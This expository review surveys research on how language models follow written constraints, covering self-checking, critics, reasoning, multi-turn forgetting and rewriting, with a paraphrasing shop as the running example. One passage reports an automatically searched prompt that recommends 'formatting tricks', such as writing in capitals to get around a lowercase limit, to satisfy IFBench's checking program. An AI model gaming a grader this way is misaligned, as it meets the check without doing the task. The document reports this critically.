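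Both results can be true, because some mistakes are easier to see than others. *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested Self-Refine on Qwen3 8B with ten benchmarks, most of them scored on whether the answer was correct. The average score rose from 60.9 to 65.0, but the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 80.2 to 73.0. When the method used the true answers to identify errors, the average rose to 72.8. Telling a model that its answer is wrong can also give away the right one, as in Winogrande, one of the ten benchmarks, where each question has only two options.

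Self-checking should work better for following rules than for mathematics, because the rules are in the prompt and checking whether a text contains a comma requires no insight.

### Finding the broken rule

Ferraz and colleagues tested the steps separately with DeCRIM, short for "decompose, critique and refine". The model answers the request, and a *decomposer* then breaks the request into a list of individual constraints. A *critic* checks the reply against each constraint. If it finds any unmet, the model writes a new reply using the request, its old reply and the critic's feedback. The cycle ends when the critic finds no unmet constraints or after ten rounds.

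Mistral 7B wrote all the replies, while the decomposer and the critic varied. The baseline prompt included the line "Make sure to follow all the provided constraints". That line alone had raised strict accuracy on RealInstruct's real user requests from 75.2% to 76.8%, but it made no difference on IFEval.

| Who lists the rules | Who looks for broken ones | RealInstruct, strict (%) | IFEval, strict (%) |
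|---|---|---|---|
| No second pass | No second pass | 76.8 | 60.1 |
| Nobody (Self-Refine) | Mistral | 77.2 | 59.5 |
| Mistral | Mistral | 75.2 | 60.1 |
| Mistral | Mistral, trained as a critic | 80.5 | 60.8 |
| The benchmark | Mistral | 78.5 | 62.3 |
| The benchmark | Mistral, trained as a critic | 82.4 | 64.9 |
| The benchmark | GPT-4 | not tested | 68.2 |
| The benchmark | The benchmark's own grader | 93.7 | 80.4 |

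(On IFEval, the grader that served as critic was the lenient version.)

The paper's introduction reports improvements of 4.8%, 7.3% and 22.0% on RealInstruct, and 1.2%, 8.0% and 33.8% on IFEval. These percentages are relative. For example, going from 76.8% to 80.5% is a gain of 3.7 percentage points, which is 4.8% of 76.8.

The critic behind the 4.8% was a copy of Mistral that the researchers had trained to imitate GPT-4-Turbo's reasoning about which constraints a reply met, so the figure also doesn't show the effect of Mistral checking its own work. When the ordinary model both wrote and checked the replies, accuracy fell by 1.6 points on RealInstruct and did not change on IFEval. A correct list of rules helped somewhat, but a better critic helped more.

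A weak critic was enough to turn a small loss on RealInstruct into a gain. In the test of judges described in the first section, the trained copy of Mistral reached an F1 of only 39.5% on unmet constraints, compared with 21.9% for ordinary Mistral.

The bottom row somewhat overstates how well the repair works. On RealInstruct, GPT-4-Turbo both gave the feedback and graded the result, so it would count a broken rule it overlooked as met both times. On IFEval, a program did both jobs and rarely misjudged whether a reply followed a rule. Even so, about half of the replies that had failed at first still failed (19.6% of all replies, down from 39.9%). A model like Mistral struggles mainly to find the broken rule, but with the harder rules it often fails at the repair too.

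Each score in the table also comes from the best round for that set-up, which slightly favours any method that gets many rounds.

Another model, Prometheus 2, compared the revised replies with the originals for general quality. On IFEval, with the benchmark's grader as critic, it chose the revision in 20.4% of cases and the original in 30.6%. On RealInstruct, it chose the revision in 33.3% and the original in 22.2%. IFEval's rules are more artificial, and revising a reply to follow them seems to make it worse more often.

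### How a check can do harm

A bad critic can lower accuracy because it sends good replies back for rewriting. The effect is easy to calculate for one round. Let s be the share of replies that already meet every rule. Let h be the share of faulty replies that the checker flags, and r the chance that a rewrite repairs one of them. Let f be the share of good replies that it flags by mistake, and d the chance that a rewrite spoils one of those. Then

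share meeting every rule afterwards = s + (1 − s) × h × r − s × f × d

Take 100 paraphrases, of which 80 are good. The checker from the first section flagged 12 of the 20 faulty ones and 4 of the 80 good ones. If rewriting repairs half of the flagged faulty paraphrases and spoils a quarter of the flagged good ones, the shop gains six good paraphrases, loses one and ends with 85. A worse checker might flag 6 faulty paraphrases and 24 good ones. At the same rates of repair and spoiling, the shop would gain three, lose six and end with 77.

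A check is less likely to help when more of the first replies are already good. If 95 of the 100 paraphrases had been good, the better checker would on average have repaired 1.5 and spoiled 1.2. A strong model therefore needs a very precise checker. The shop has one for rules 1 to 4, because code that counts sentences and words does not raise false alarms.

### Thirty-four models and a checklist

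Mistral 7B is a small model from 2023, so its failure to check itself might be weak evidence about stronger ones. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, on 1,000 difficult problems. These include essay questions from Korean universities, questions from the California bar exam, and mathematics. Each problem comes with a checklist of about ten yes-or-no items, and an answer passes only if GPT-4.1 marks every item as met. The models could revise their answers up to four times.

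Revising their answers without help barely improved the models' overall scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, went from 29.5% to 31.3%. The largest overall gain was 2.6 points, for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the largest loss was 2.5 points, for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Law was a partial exception. Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points there and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0.

The models also stopped too early, signaling that they were finished after three or four answers on average, when most of those answers still failed.

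Scores were much higher with guided refinement, in which the prompt listed the items that the last answer had missed. Claude Opus 4.1 rose from 18.7% to 98.4%, GPT-5 reached 79.0%, and Llama 3.1 8B rose from 1.4% to 30.1%.

But this feedback reveals part of the answer. The researchers built most of the checklists from reference answers, so an item can contain something the model was supposed to work out. A bar exam checklist might ask whether the essay explains that an oral agreement to sell land is unenforceable. A model that missed this point then only has to add it. The checklist items are marking criteria that the model doesn't see when it first answers, whereas the shop's rules are in the prompt from the start.

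For two models, Lee and colleagues also tried a condition closer to following a guideline, in which the model saw the whole checklist when revising but was not told which items it had missed.

| Help given when revising | Llama 3.1 70B (%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First answer, before any revision | 4.7 | 29.5 |
| No help | 4.6 | 31.3 |
| The whole checklist | 48.2 | 75.8 |
| Only the items that the last answer missed | 69.7 | 94.7 |

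The last three rows give the score of the fifth answer. Giving Gemini the criteria raised its score by 44.5 points, and telling it which ones it had missed added another 18.9. Lee and colleagues conclude that models have some ability to refine their answers but struggle to determine what needs fixing. That is fair, but "what needs fixing" covers two problems. A model may fail to identify a point the examiners want, or it may have the criteria and fail to detect that its essay lacks that point. Only the second problem resembles breaking a written rule.

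Most of the improvement came in the second answer, when the models first had the checklist. Gemini scored 70.7% on that answer and Llama 45.0%. Three more rounds of checking against the same list added only 5.1 points for Gemini and 3.2 for Llama. The comparison didn't include a first answer written with the checklist, which might have scored about as well as the second answer did.

In another experiment, the models received only half of the items on each checklist. They addressed those items but mostly left the others alone, so specific criticism apparently did not prompt them to check the rest of the answer.

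### Reasoning before the answer

Many current models reason at length before they reply, and could in principle do all four steps during that reasoning. But in *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning often made models follow fewer of the rules. They prompted models with and without an instruction to think step by step, and measured the share of rules each answer met. They used two benchmarks, IFEval and ComplexBench. ComplexBench has more rules per request, and some depend on others, so missing one can mean missing several.

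Li and colleagues also tried a *self-reflection* prompt. The model reviewed its reasoning and first answer, then kept or revised that answer.

| Model | IFEval: plain | IFEval: reasoning | IFEval: reasoning, then reflection | ComplexBench: plain | ComplexBench: reasoning | ComplexBench: reasoning, then reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6 | 90.2 | 92.1 | 69.8 | 67.0 | 67.8 |
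| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.2 | 84.3 | 88.3 | 71.2 | 71.1 | 65.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.6 | 77.3 | 84.3 | 66.8 | 60.2 | 61.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.2 | 59.0 | 65.1 | 55.8 | 54.9 | 49.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49.0 | 40.7 | 34.9 | 36.0 | 26.0 | 23.7 |

Step-by-step prompting lowered ComplexBench scores for every model and IFEval scores for every model except Mixtral. The losses were small for the two strongest models in the table and large for the Llama models.

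The researchers read more than 1,500 cases and found that reasoning tended to help models meet exact requirements of form, such as producing valid JSON or using a rare letter six times. In one case, a user asked for a fashion company name and wanted the model to repeat the request first. Claude 3.7 Sonnet paraphrased the request when it answered directly, but copied it exactly after reasoning. In other cases, reasoning led models to focus on the content and forget a simple limit, or to add a helpful remark that broke a rule. Assigning expert roles caused similar failures in Ji and colleagues' experiments.

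Li and colleagues suggest that reasoning draws the model's attention away from the rules. "Attention" has a technical meaning here. For each new token, the model assigns weights to all earlier tokens, which determine how much each one contributes. For a given layer and step, the paper defines

constraint attention = total weight on the tokens that state the rules / number of those tokens

This average was usually lower during the answer if the model had reasoned first. Some of the drop is unavoidable because the weights add up to 1 and have more tokens to cover after a long stretch of reasoning. If the reasoning restates the rules, the model can also draw on the restatement, which the measure does not count. In one small Qwen model, though, the drop was larger on average when reasoning had hurt the answer than when it had helped. That fits the explanation but does not show which caused which.

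The paper makes self-reflection look more effective than it is because it measures the gains against scores after reasoning. Compared with simply answering, reflection improved IFEval scores for only seven of 13 models. On ComplexBench, all five models in the table scored lower with reflection than when they simply answered. A rewrite can break more rules when a reply has to satisfy many connected ones, which may explain the difference between the benchmarks.

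The same caution applies to the other remedies. Putting worked examples in the prompt sharply lowered most of the Llama models' scores on IFEval. Letting the model decide whether to reason brought small gains on IFEval and did better on ComplexBench. Li and colleagues most recommend a separate classifier, trained for each model, that predicts from the request whether reasoning will help. On IFEval, ten of the 13 models scored lower with the classifier than when they answered without reasoning, although the researchers tested the classifier on half of the prompts, so the scores are not exactly comparable. For most of these models, leaving out the instruction to reason would have taken less computation and worked at least as well.

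These results need further testing before they can be applied to today's reasoning models. Most of the study's losses come from telling ordinary models to think step by step. The differences were small where it compared models trained to reason with their ordinary counterparts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 0.4 points on IFEval and 0.8 on ComplexBench with its reasoning mode on, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 1.9 and 0.1 points below DeepSeek-V3. In Xu and colleagues' newer result, from the first section, reasoning mode clearly helped, raising Qwen3.5 27B's score on format rules by 15 points. *ImpRIF* (2026) trained models specifically to reason through requests with implicit and connected constraints, and reports substantial gains on several benchmarks of complex instructions.

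### Repairing a reply without rewriting it

A complete rewrite can break rules that the old reply followed. Suppose the old reply met five of six rules, and the rewrite has a 95% chance of keeping each of those five. The chance of keeping all five is 0.95⁵, or 77%. If the rewrite fixes the broken rule 80% of the time, only about 62% of the new replies will meet all six.

Park reports that complete regeneration often dropped good elements of the earlier reply and violated constraints that the earlier reply had met. Park's method, Re5, therefore changes only the parts that the feedback concerns. For the paraphrase with two sentences, that means replacing the full stop after "here" with ", so" and leaving the order number unchanged.

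Park gives no figure that isolates the effect of this choice, but RefineBench has a related one. Between DeepSeek-R1's second and third answers, 19.1% of judgments changed from correct to incorrect and 8.1% changed the other way. These must be judgments of single checklist items, because only about 8% of the model's answers passed as a whole. The model also reasoned much less after its first answer and mostly confirmed what it had written, so the losses may come from careless revision as well as from rewriting everything.

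Re5 also checks replies more carefully than a general request to find mistakes would. It first looks for structural faults, such as repeated passages, and regenerates the reply if it finds any. Then it checks the task and each type of constraint with a separate prompt. For length constraints, a program does the counting and the model only judges whether the number is within the limit. Re5 passes on a short summary of the problems instead of the full evaluation.

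Park removed these parts one at a time. With all the parts in place, the checks produced usable scores 97.3% of the time. When a single prompt was used to evaluate all the constraints together, that rate fell to 52.7%, and the share of comparisons in which a judge preferred the revised reply fell from 65.8% to 48.1%. Ferraz and colleagues had also found that GPT-4-Turbo judged constraints better one at a time.

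The preference figures cover only the 11,686 of 30,000 replies that Re5's own evaluation had scored as improved. Some of the rest may have had nothing to improve. The paper's gain on IFEval, from 61.7% to 64.3%, comes from training Llama 3.3 70B on the revised replies, so the shop can't use it to estimate how much a second prompt would achieve.

Local repair suits a long report with one bad heading better than a fifteen-word question, where every rule governs the same few words. Changing any part can also break rules about the whole text, such as a total word count, so the shop would still have to recheck all six rules after each repair.

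### Letting a search design the passes

People usually choose the number of passes and the wording of each by hand. Zhou and Cheng automated both choices. Their method starts with a single plain prompt, then tries rewriting a prompt, adding another pass, or splitting one prompt into two consecutive ones. To propose a rewrite or an extra pass, the model examines its work on three training examples. A change remains a candidate if it does well on a larger set of examples. After 10 to 20 rounds, the method uses the best sequence for all later requests.

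On IFBench, with 300 test prompts, the results were:

| Method | Qwen3.5 9B (%) | GPT-4.1 mini (%) | Calls to the model per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 38.7 | 37.3 | 1 |
| Self-Refine | 47.7 | 42.3 | up to 7 |
| Searched sequence | 47.7 | 42.3 | 2 for Qwen, 3 for GPT |

Self-Refine did far better here than with Mistral, gaining 9 points with Qwen and 5 with GPT-4.1 mini, or 27 and 15 more prompts out of 300. This is the best sign so far that newer models, even small ones, can improve their compliance by checking their own work. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of criticism from that of additional computation, because a single answer was limited to 4,096 tokens, while Self-Refine could use that many in every call.

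The searched sequences scored exactly the same as Self-Refine on both models and used fewer calls. Surprisingly, the sequence for Qwen doesn't include a check of an earlier answer. Its first prompt asks for a list of the constraints, any conflicts between them and a plan for resolving those conflicts, and tells the model not to write the reply yet. The second prompt asks for the reply. GPT-4.1 mini's sequence also begins with a list and a plan, followed by the answer and then a pass about format.

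So listing the rules beforehand worked as well as looking for violations afterwards. Vasileva found no consistent benefit from asking for a plan first, but that test used different rules and models. Making a separate call to the model may also matter. When the search could not split prompts, it produced one long prompt telling Qwen to parse, plan and verify before replying. That prompt scored 42.3%, about halfway between the plain prompt and the two-step sequence.

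The shop should read such a prompt before using it. Qwen's first prompt puts exact counts and output formats above fidelity of meaning, and recommends "formatting tricks", such as writing in capitals to get around a limit on lowercase words. The search optimised the sequence for IFBench's checking program, which rewards this approach. Applied to the shop's guideline, the same priorities would put the fifteen-word limit ahead of rule 5, so a paraphrase that left out the refund to save words would be the intended result.

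## What happens when a second prompt rewrites earlier output under new constraints?

The shop has a paraphrase that follows all six rules: "Order 4417 still isn't here, so can I cancel it for a refund?" It now wants a version without "order", "cancel" and "refund", to test whether its software still understands customers who avoid the obvious words. The staff send a second prompt with the paraphrase and the ban. This prompt adds a new rule, whereas a prompt that asks a model to check its own answer repeats old ones. Asking a model to halve the length of a report or rewrite a medical leaflet for children also adds a new rule to existing text.

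When a second prompt adds a constraint, the model has to meet it and also keep everything that was already right. Some tests, such as the rewriting version of IFBench by Pyatkin and colleagues, measure only whether the model meets the new constraint. The first message in that version is a plain task without constraints, so the test can't measure whether the model still follows earlier ones.

### Same conversation or new prompt

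The model receives everything that came before the ban if the staff type it into the same conversation, but only what they paste if they open a new one.

| Second prompt | Six rules | Customer's question | First paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same conversation | yes | yes | yes |
| New prompt with the paraphrase and the ban | no | no | yes |
| New prompt with everything pasted in | yes | yes | yes |
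| New prompt with the question and all seven rules | yes | yes | no |

The second row takes the least work but is the riskiest, because its prompt doesn't tell the model to keep the number 4417 or stay within fifteen words. If the first paraphrase had already dropped the refund, the model could not restore it. The third row has the same information as the first, but in one message and without any abandoned drafts. The last row uses a single prompt with no rewrite, and is the baseline that any two-step method has to beat.

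*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and three smaller open models on shortened versions of real conversations. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary, or keeping only the latest exchange, often worked at least as well as keeping the full text. Deleting everything before the current message made replies clearly worse, although 36.4% of the later requests made sense on their own.

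These results don't mean that the shop can trim the conversation freely, because GPT-5 judged the replies on quality and relevance, and nobody checked them against a list of rules. Keeping only the latest exchange would delete a guideline sent in the first message, and a model that has to rewrite a text needs the text itself rather than a summary.

### When two steps beat one

Let p be the chance that the first reply meets each of n rules, k the chance that the rewrite keeps a rule that the first reply met, and q the chance that it meets the new rule. If misses are independent, as in the pⁿ model, and the rewrite repairs nothing, then

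share meeting every rule = pⁿ × kⁿ × q

With six rules at p = 0.95, k = 0.98 and q = 0.95, this gives 0.735 × 0.886 × 0.95, or about 62%. Suppose one prompt with all seven rules meets each of them 93% of the time, because the extra rule makes the others slightly harder to follow. That gives 0.93⁷, or about 60%. If k drops to 0.97, the two-step result falls to about 58%, which is worse than the single prompt. The methods break even at a k of about 0.975, so the shop would have to measure preservation quite precisely to know which is better.

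The 93% is also only an assumption. If each added rule caused the average drop of about 8% seen in Vasileva's tests, the one-prompt rate would fall from 95% to about 88% per rule, and the share of perfect replies would fall to 40%. But if the second prompt repeats the old rules, it also contains seven rules, and having that many could lower k too.

The two-step method uses two calls to the model, and the shop could instead use those calls to try the single prompt twice. If the attempts were independent and the shop could recognise a good reply, at least one would be good 1 − 0.4² of the time, or 84%. That figure is optimistic, because repeated attempts tend to fail together, as in Vasileva's tests, and the shop's program can't check meaning or tone. Still, a fair comparison would give both methods two calls.

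### Rules that disappear between messages

He, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-IF*, measured what happens to old constraints when new ones arrive. They extended prompts from IFEval into 4,501 conversations in eight languages. Each has three user messages, the second and third add a constraint, and all earlier constraints still apply. People removed conversations in which the constraints contradicted each other. The team tested 14 models, including these:

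| Model | First message (%) | Second (%) | Third (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 87.7 | 78.3 | 70.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85.4 | 78.2 | 70.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 83.7 | 71.5 | 60.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81.7 | 70.5 | 63.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 72.5 | 57.0 | 49.6 |

Some of this decline comes from how the score is calculated. It averages per-constraint accuracy with the share of conversations in which the model followed every constraint, each under strict and loose scoring. If a model met each constraint 90% of the time, going from one constraint in the first message to three in the third would lower its score from 90% to about 81%, even without any forgetting. The score for o1-preview fell 17 points, roughly twice that 9-point drop.

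To separate out the forgetting, He and colleagues calculated two ratios:

- forgetting ratio = constraints followed before but broken now / constraints followed before
- correction ratio = constraints broken before but followed now / constraints broken before

The forgetting ratio corresponds to 1 − k in the shop's formula. It was lowest for o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the larger Llama models, and highest for the two Gemini models. Surprisingly, models usually forgot more between the first and second replies, which is the only transition in two-step rewriting, than between the second and third.

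The correction ratio was about 25% for the two o1 models and lower for the rest. A rewrite therefore sometimes fixes an earlier mistake, which the calculation above ignored. If the rewrite had a 25% chance of fixing each broken rule, the shop's two-step result would rise from 62% to 67%. The team credits the o1 models' hidden reasoning for their better corrections. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from two models made by one company.

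A model can fail late in a conversation while still following its earlier instructions. In one task from Xu and colleagues, the first message set a rule about quotation marks and the third required each sentence to begin with the last word of the one before. Claude Opus 4.6 followed the old rule but broke the new one, ending a sentence with "sea" and starting the next with "Sea-light". In their other example, the model does seem to have lost an earlier rule. A system prompt limited the model's knowledge to early 2023 and told it to say so. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept the requested tone but presented its advice as current in June 2024.

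Models also have difficulty going back to an earlier version. *MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) included 41 conversations in which a user revises a schedule, an email or some code several times and then asks for a change to an earlier version, such as the plan before the workshop's end time moved. The model has to work out which version the user means, copy it correctly and then edit it. Human raters passed 39.0% of o1-preview's replies, 24.4% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and 17.1% of GPT-4o's.

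These percentages are a poor guide to how often such edits fail in ordinary use, because the team kept only conversations that at least three of six leading models had failed. Llama 3.2 3B, a tiny model that was not among the six, scored 36.6% under an automatic judge, which differs from o1-preview's score by only one conversation out of 41. The test does show that the problem exists, and a new prompt containing only the right version avoids it.

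### Does the earlier conversation do the harm?

Neither benchmark compares a conversation with a single prompt that contains the same constraints. Harada and colleagues found that compliance fell as the number of instructions grew, whether the instructions were given together or one message at a time, so the benchmarks' falling scores alone don't show that the conversation format caused the decline.

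In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) compared giving models an instruction piece by piece over several messages with giving it all in one message. They split 600 instructions for six tasks, such as writing code or querying a database, into small pieces. In one arithmetic problem, the user first asks how long Jay needs to prepare for a snowball fight, and only later mentions how many snowballs he makes in an hour and how many melt. GPT-4o mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. The 15 tested models also received each instruction whole, and as a list of all the pieces in one message.

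Average performance was 39% lower when the pieces of an instruction came one at a time. When the pieces came together in a list, models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the wording of the pieces was not the problem. The models' best runs got only somewhat worse, but the gap between good and bad runs on the same instruction more than doubled. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, splitting the instruction over just two messages was enough to lower performance. Models tended to answer too early, fill the gaps with guesses and then build on those guesses.

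The shop's first prompt, by contrast, is complete, so the model doesn't have to guess, and the first paraphrase is a correct answer to it. The 39% figure is therefore probably too pessimistic for a planned rewrite. It applies better to staff who think of their rules one by one while chatting.

Newer models still have the problem. On the same tasks, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, found a gap of 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5 and 22.4 for the small open model Qwen3 14B. They then tested whether the models' own earlier replies caused the gap. They took finished conversations, kept the user's messages unchanged, replaced every model reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write the last reply again.

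The average score rose from 55.0 to 57.7. That is about a seventh of the average gap, so the content of the earlier replies seems to explain only a small part of that gap. Scores rose by 22.3 points on tasks that required calls to outside tools but fell by 13.3 on writing code, where an earlier draft may help. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 14.9 points lower without its earlier replies. Filler text as long as the original replies had nearly the same effect as the single word, so the benefit doesn't come from shortening the conversation.

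On tasks with a simple pass or fail, the replacement turned 50.9% of failed conversations into successes and 14.7% of successful ones into failures. The first figure probably overstates the benefit, since some failed conversations would succeed by luck if run again. When Li and colleagues repeated 60 of their most influential single replacements, only 43 gave the same kind of result in all three runs. They also found almost no relation between a reply's position and the effect of removing it, so position gives no simple rule for choosing which replies to delete.

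Huang and colleagues give an example much closer to a planned rewrite. A user asked for code to analyse data with a method called UMAP, and later wrote "use t-SNE instead". When the model could see its old code, it changed the method but kept a distance setting from UMAP, which introduced a bug. Without the old code, it wrote the new version correctly. Similarly, a model given a paraphrase that begins "Order 4417 still isn't here" may swap three words and keep the rest, even where the new ban calls for a different sentence.

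### Repeating the rules

The easiest remedy is to restate the old requirements. Laban and colleagues tried this in two ways on four of their tasks. In one, every message repeated all the pieces of the instruction so far. In the other, the conversation ran as usual and a final message repeated all the pieces.

| How the model received the instruction | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Whole, in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
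| All pieces listed in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One new piece per message, earlier ones repeated | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per message, then all repeated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

Repetition at the end recovered about half of the loss. In both the second and last rows, the model's latest message contained every piece, and the main difference was the conversation that came before it. That conversation lowered GPT-4o mini's score by 18 points and GPT-4o's by 14. This is the best argument for pasting everything into a new prompt, although both models are old and their earlier answers were often wrong, whereas the shop's first paraphrase may be correct.

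Repetition also helped in other tests. In *MMMT-IF*, Epstein, Yao and colleagues (2024) had three leading models of the time answer questions about images while the user added rules about the form of the answers. The models followed 81% of the rules in the first turn and 64% in the twentieth, and repeating all the rules at the end produced the 22-point gain mentioned earlier. *When History Helps and Hurts* (2026), a study of models that handle media such as images as well as text, found that restating an earlier question repaired between 12.7% and 35.3% of cases in one test and harmed at most 1.0%. The models could usually recall the question when asked, but still failed to apply it.

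The part of the prompt that is repeated also matters. In multiple-choice versions of that test, restating the answer options raised scores by 41.4 and 62.5 points in two models, while restating only the question raised them by 14.8 and 12.5. For the shop, a second prompt that repeats all six rules in full is likely to work better than one that says "keep following the guideline."

### Changes that nobody requested

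A rewrite can follow every written rule and still alter something that the user wanted to keep. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, measured this with four properties that a program can score: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Each text becomes a point with four coordinates between 0 and 1, and a request such as "make this harder to read" becomes a movement from that point in a certain direction. The team then calculates two errors:

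- miscalibration = distance from the goal along the requested direction / length of the requested movement
- orthogonality = movement at right angles to the requested direction / length of the actual movement

Suppose a text has difficulty 0.3 and formality 0.3, and the user wants difficulty 0.6 with formality unchanged. The rewrite has difficulty 0.5 and formality 0.6. It falls 0.1 short of the requested 0.3 increase in difficulty, so miscalibration is 0.1/0.3, or 0.33. The text moves 0.2 in the requested direction and 0.3 at right angles to it, so orthogonality is 0.3/√(0.2² + 0.3²), or 0.83.

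In the main test of 2,048 requests, Llama 3.3 70B had the best median orthogonality, 0.718. At that value, a text moves about as far off the requested direction as along it. Larger and newer models came closer to the requested amount of change but had nearly the same side effects. Orthogonality somewhat overstates unrequested changes, because most requests asked for changes in three properties at once, and changing one too much relative to the others also moves the text off the requested direction.

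When told to make a text harder to read, with no instruction about formality, Llama 3.3 70B usually made it more formal too. It also did worse when reading difficulty and formality had to move in opposite directions. The median distance from the goal was 0.535 for requests such as "harder to read and less formal", compared with 0.404 when both had to rise or fall together. The shop's ban on "refund" could have a similar side effect if the model replaces the word with "reimbursement", which would break rule 6 because few customers write that way.

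Chang and colleagues tried adding "don't change anything else" to prompts for Llama 3.1 8B, along with more detailed instructions and a request to explain the edits first, but side effects remained severe with every version of the prompt. Dropping the warning and adding specific directions brought the model closer to the requested amount of change; median miscalibration fell from 0.667 to 0.444. The warning may have made the model too cautious.

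The most cautious rewrite is a copy of the source. In a simpler test with one requested change, the same model returned the source text unchanged in 135 of 1,024 cases. A copy keeps every old property, so a test of preservation alone would reward it. After reinforcement learning on the distance from the goal, the model stopped copying and the average distance fell from 0.300 to 0.119, but orthogonality hardly changed (0.147 before and 0.160 after).

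Generating several rewrites and choosing the best worked without any training. With four attempts per request, the 8-billion-parameter model beat a single attempt by GPT-4.1, with a median distance of 0.404 against 0.429 (lower is better). The team chose the best attempt using the same measurements that produced the final score, so a user without a program to make those measurements would probably see a smaller gain.

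Losses also add up over repeated edits. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 models on long editing jobs in 52 professional fields. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had corrupted an average of 25% of the content after 20 interactions. The errors were rare and severe rather than a steady loss of about 1.4% per interaction, so a user could check several edits, find nothing wrong and still end up with a damaged document.

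### Rewriting the output or returning to the source

Cegin, Pecher and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of diversity incentives on sample diversity and downstream model performance*, ran an experiment very similar to the shop's project. They wanted varied paraphrases for training *classifiers*, programs that sort texts into categories. Five models, including GPT-4 and Mistral 7B, first paraphrased sentences from six datasets with a plain prompt. A second round then used the results in one of three ways:

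- *Taboo words*: the model paraphrased the original sentence again, without three words that were especially typical of the first round's paraphrases in that category.
- *Chaining*: the model paraphrased its own most unusual paraphrases instead of the originals.
- *Hints*: the model paraphrased the original again, with unusual earlier paraphrases of it as examples.

The team checked half of the paraphrases by hand and found none that had changed the meaning, so a further step doesn't have to cause drift when the sentences are short and the task is simple. These were complete paraphrases with at most three banned words and no other rules that the further step could break.

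Taboo words increased the number of different words in all 30 combinations of model and dataset, by roughly 2% to 10%. The paper reports that the increase was not statistically significant. But if the team ran its test separately on the five repeats of each combination, it could not have reached the 5% level, because the smallest possible p-value with five pairs is 0.0625. An increase in all 30 combinations is unlikely to be due to chance. The effect is probably real but small, partly because some taboo words were unrelated to the sentence.

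Chaining, the only method that rewrote earlier output, increased the number of different words in 10 of the 30 combinations. With GPT-4, it also produced the most empty or garbled replies, about 5%. The team cites earlier work in which paraphrases got steadily worse as models reused their own output. For the shop, this favours adding the ban to the customer's original question and using the first round only to choose which words to ban.

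More varied wording did not reliably make better training data. Cegin and colleagues trained two classifiers on the second round's paraphrases, and hints helped most often. With Mistral 7B as the classifier, hints raised average accuracy in 25 of 30 combinations, 14 of them significantly, while taboo words brought nine significant gains and two significant losses. A prompt that combined hints with taboo words did worse than the separate methods. The researchers suspect that it gave the model too much to do at once and suggest splitting it into a chain of tasks, but they did not test this.

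None of these studies compares one prompt with two at equal cost under the shop's conditions. Baheti, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) come closest in *Multi-Attribute Constraint Satisfaction via Language Model Rewriting*. They trained TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, to rewrite restaurant and shop reviews to target levels of positivity and complexity, with 25 combinations of targets. Every method could produce five rewrites per target. One made five separate attempts from the original review, another rewrote its own latest version each time, and a third did the same but kept a new version only if it came closer to the target.

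| Training and input | Five separate attempts (%) | Rewriting the latest version (%) | Keeping only improvements (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 82.4 | 80.9 | 82.7 |
| Latest version and original review | 83.3 | 84.9 | 84.7 |

The percentages are the share of targets that each method reached. Without the original in the prompt, rewriting a rewrite did slightly worse than making five fresh attempts, and the successful texts drifted a little further from the review's content. With the original included, rewriting did slightly better, and most of the drift disappeared. The differences are only a point or two, and the model had special training for the task and programs that scored its progress. Still, including the source adds only one sentence to each of the shop's prompts, and without it the model can't check that its rewrite still includes everything the customer asked for.

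## When a model breaks a guideline, is the prompt at fault or the model?

If a shop's model keeps leaving out the order number, the shop has to decide whether to rewrite its guideline or pay for a stronger model. Failure under one prompt doesn't settle this, because it shows only that this prompt did not work.

In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) report a case in which the prompt caused much of the failure. GPT-4.1 mini met every rule in 18 of 42 IFBench requests when its task instruction was "Answer the user's request." GPT-5 then rewrote the prompt to make the model list the constraints, plan, and check a draft before giving its final response. With the new prompt, the model passed 28 requests, including 12 of the 24 it had failed. It was evidently already able to meet most of those 12. The other 12 may still be beyond the model, or they may need another prompt.

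### Best, average and worst

When several prompts ask for the same thing, there are three ways to sum up the results, and each answers a different question.

- The *average* over prompts estimates what people will get if they word the request in their own way, provided that the tested prompts resemble theirs.
- The *worst* result shows how badly an unlucky wording can turn out, which matters if every employee writes their own prompt.
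- The *best* result comes closest to measuring ability. It is still only a lower limit, since someone may find a better prompt tomorrow.

WISE showed that a change of wording can change how models rank, and so can the choice between these measures. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 559 chess puzzles. With the same one-sentence instruction, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite solved 26.3%, behind GPT-5.6 Luna at 31.7% and Muse Spark 1.2 at 31.9%. The team then ran up to six automatic prompt search methods on each model. Flash Lite's best result was 33.9% and Muse Spark's was 32.7%, while no method improved Luna's average.

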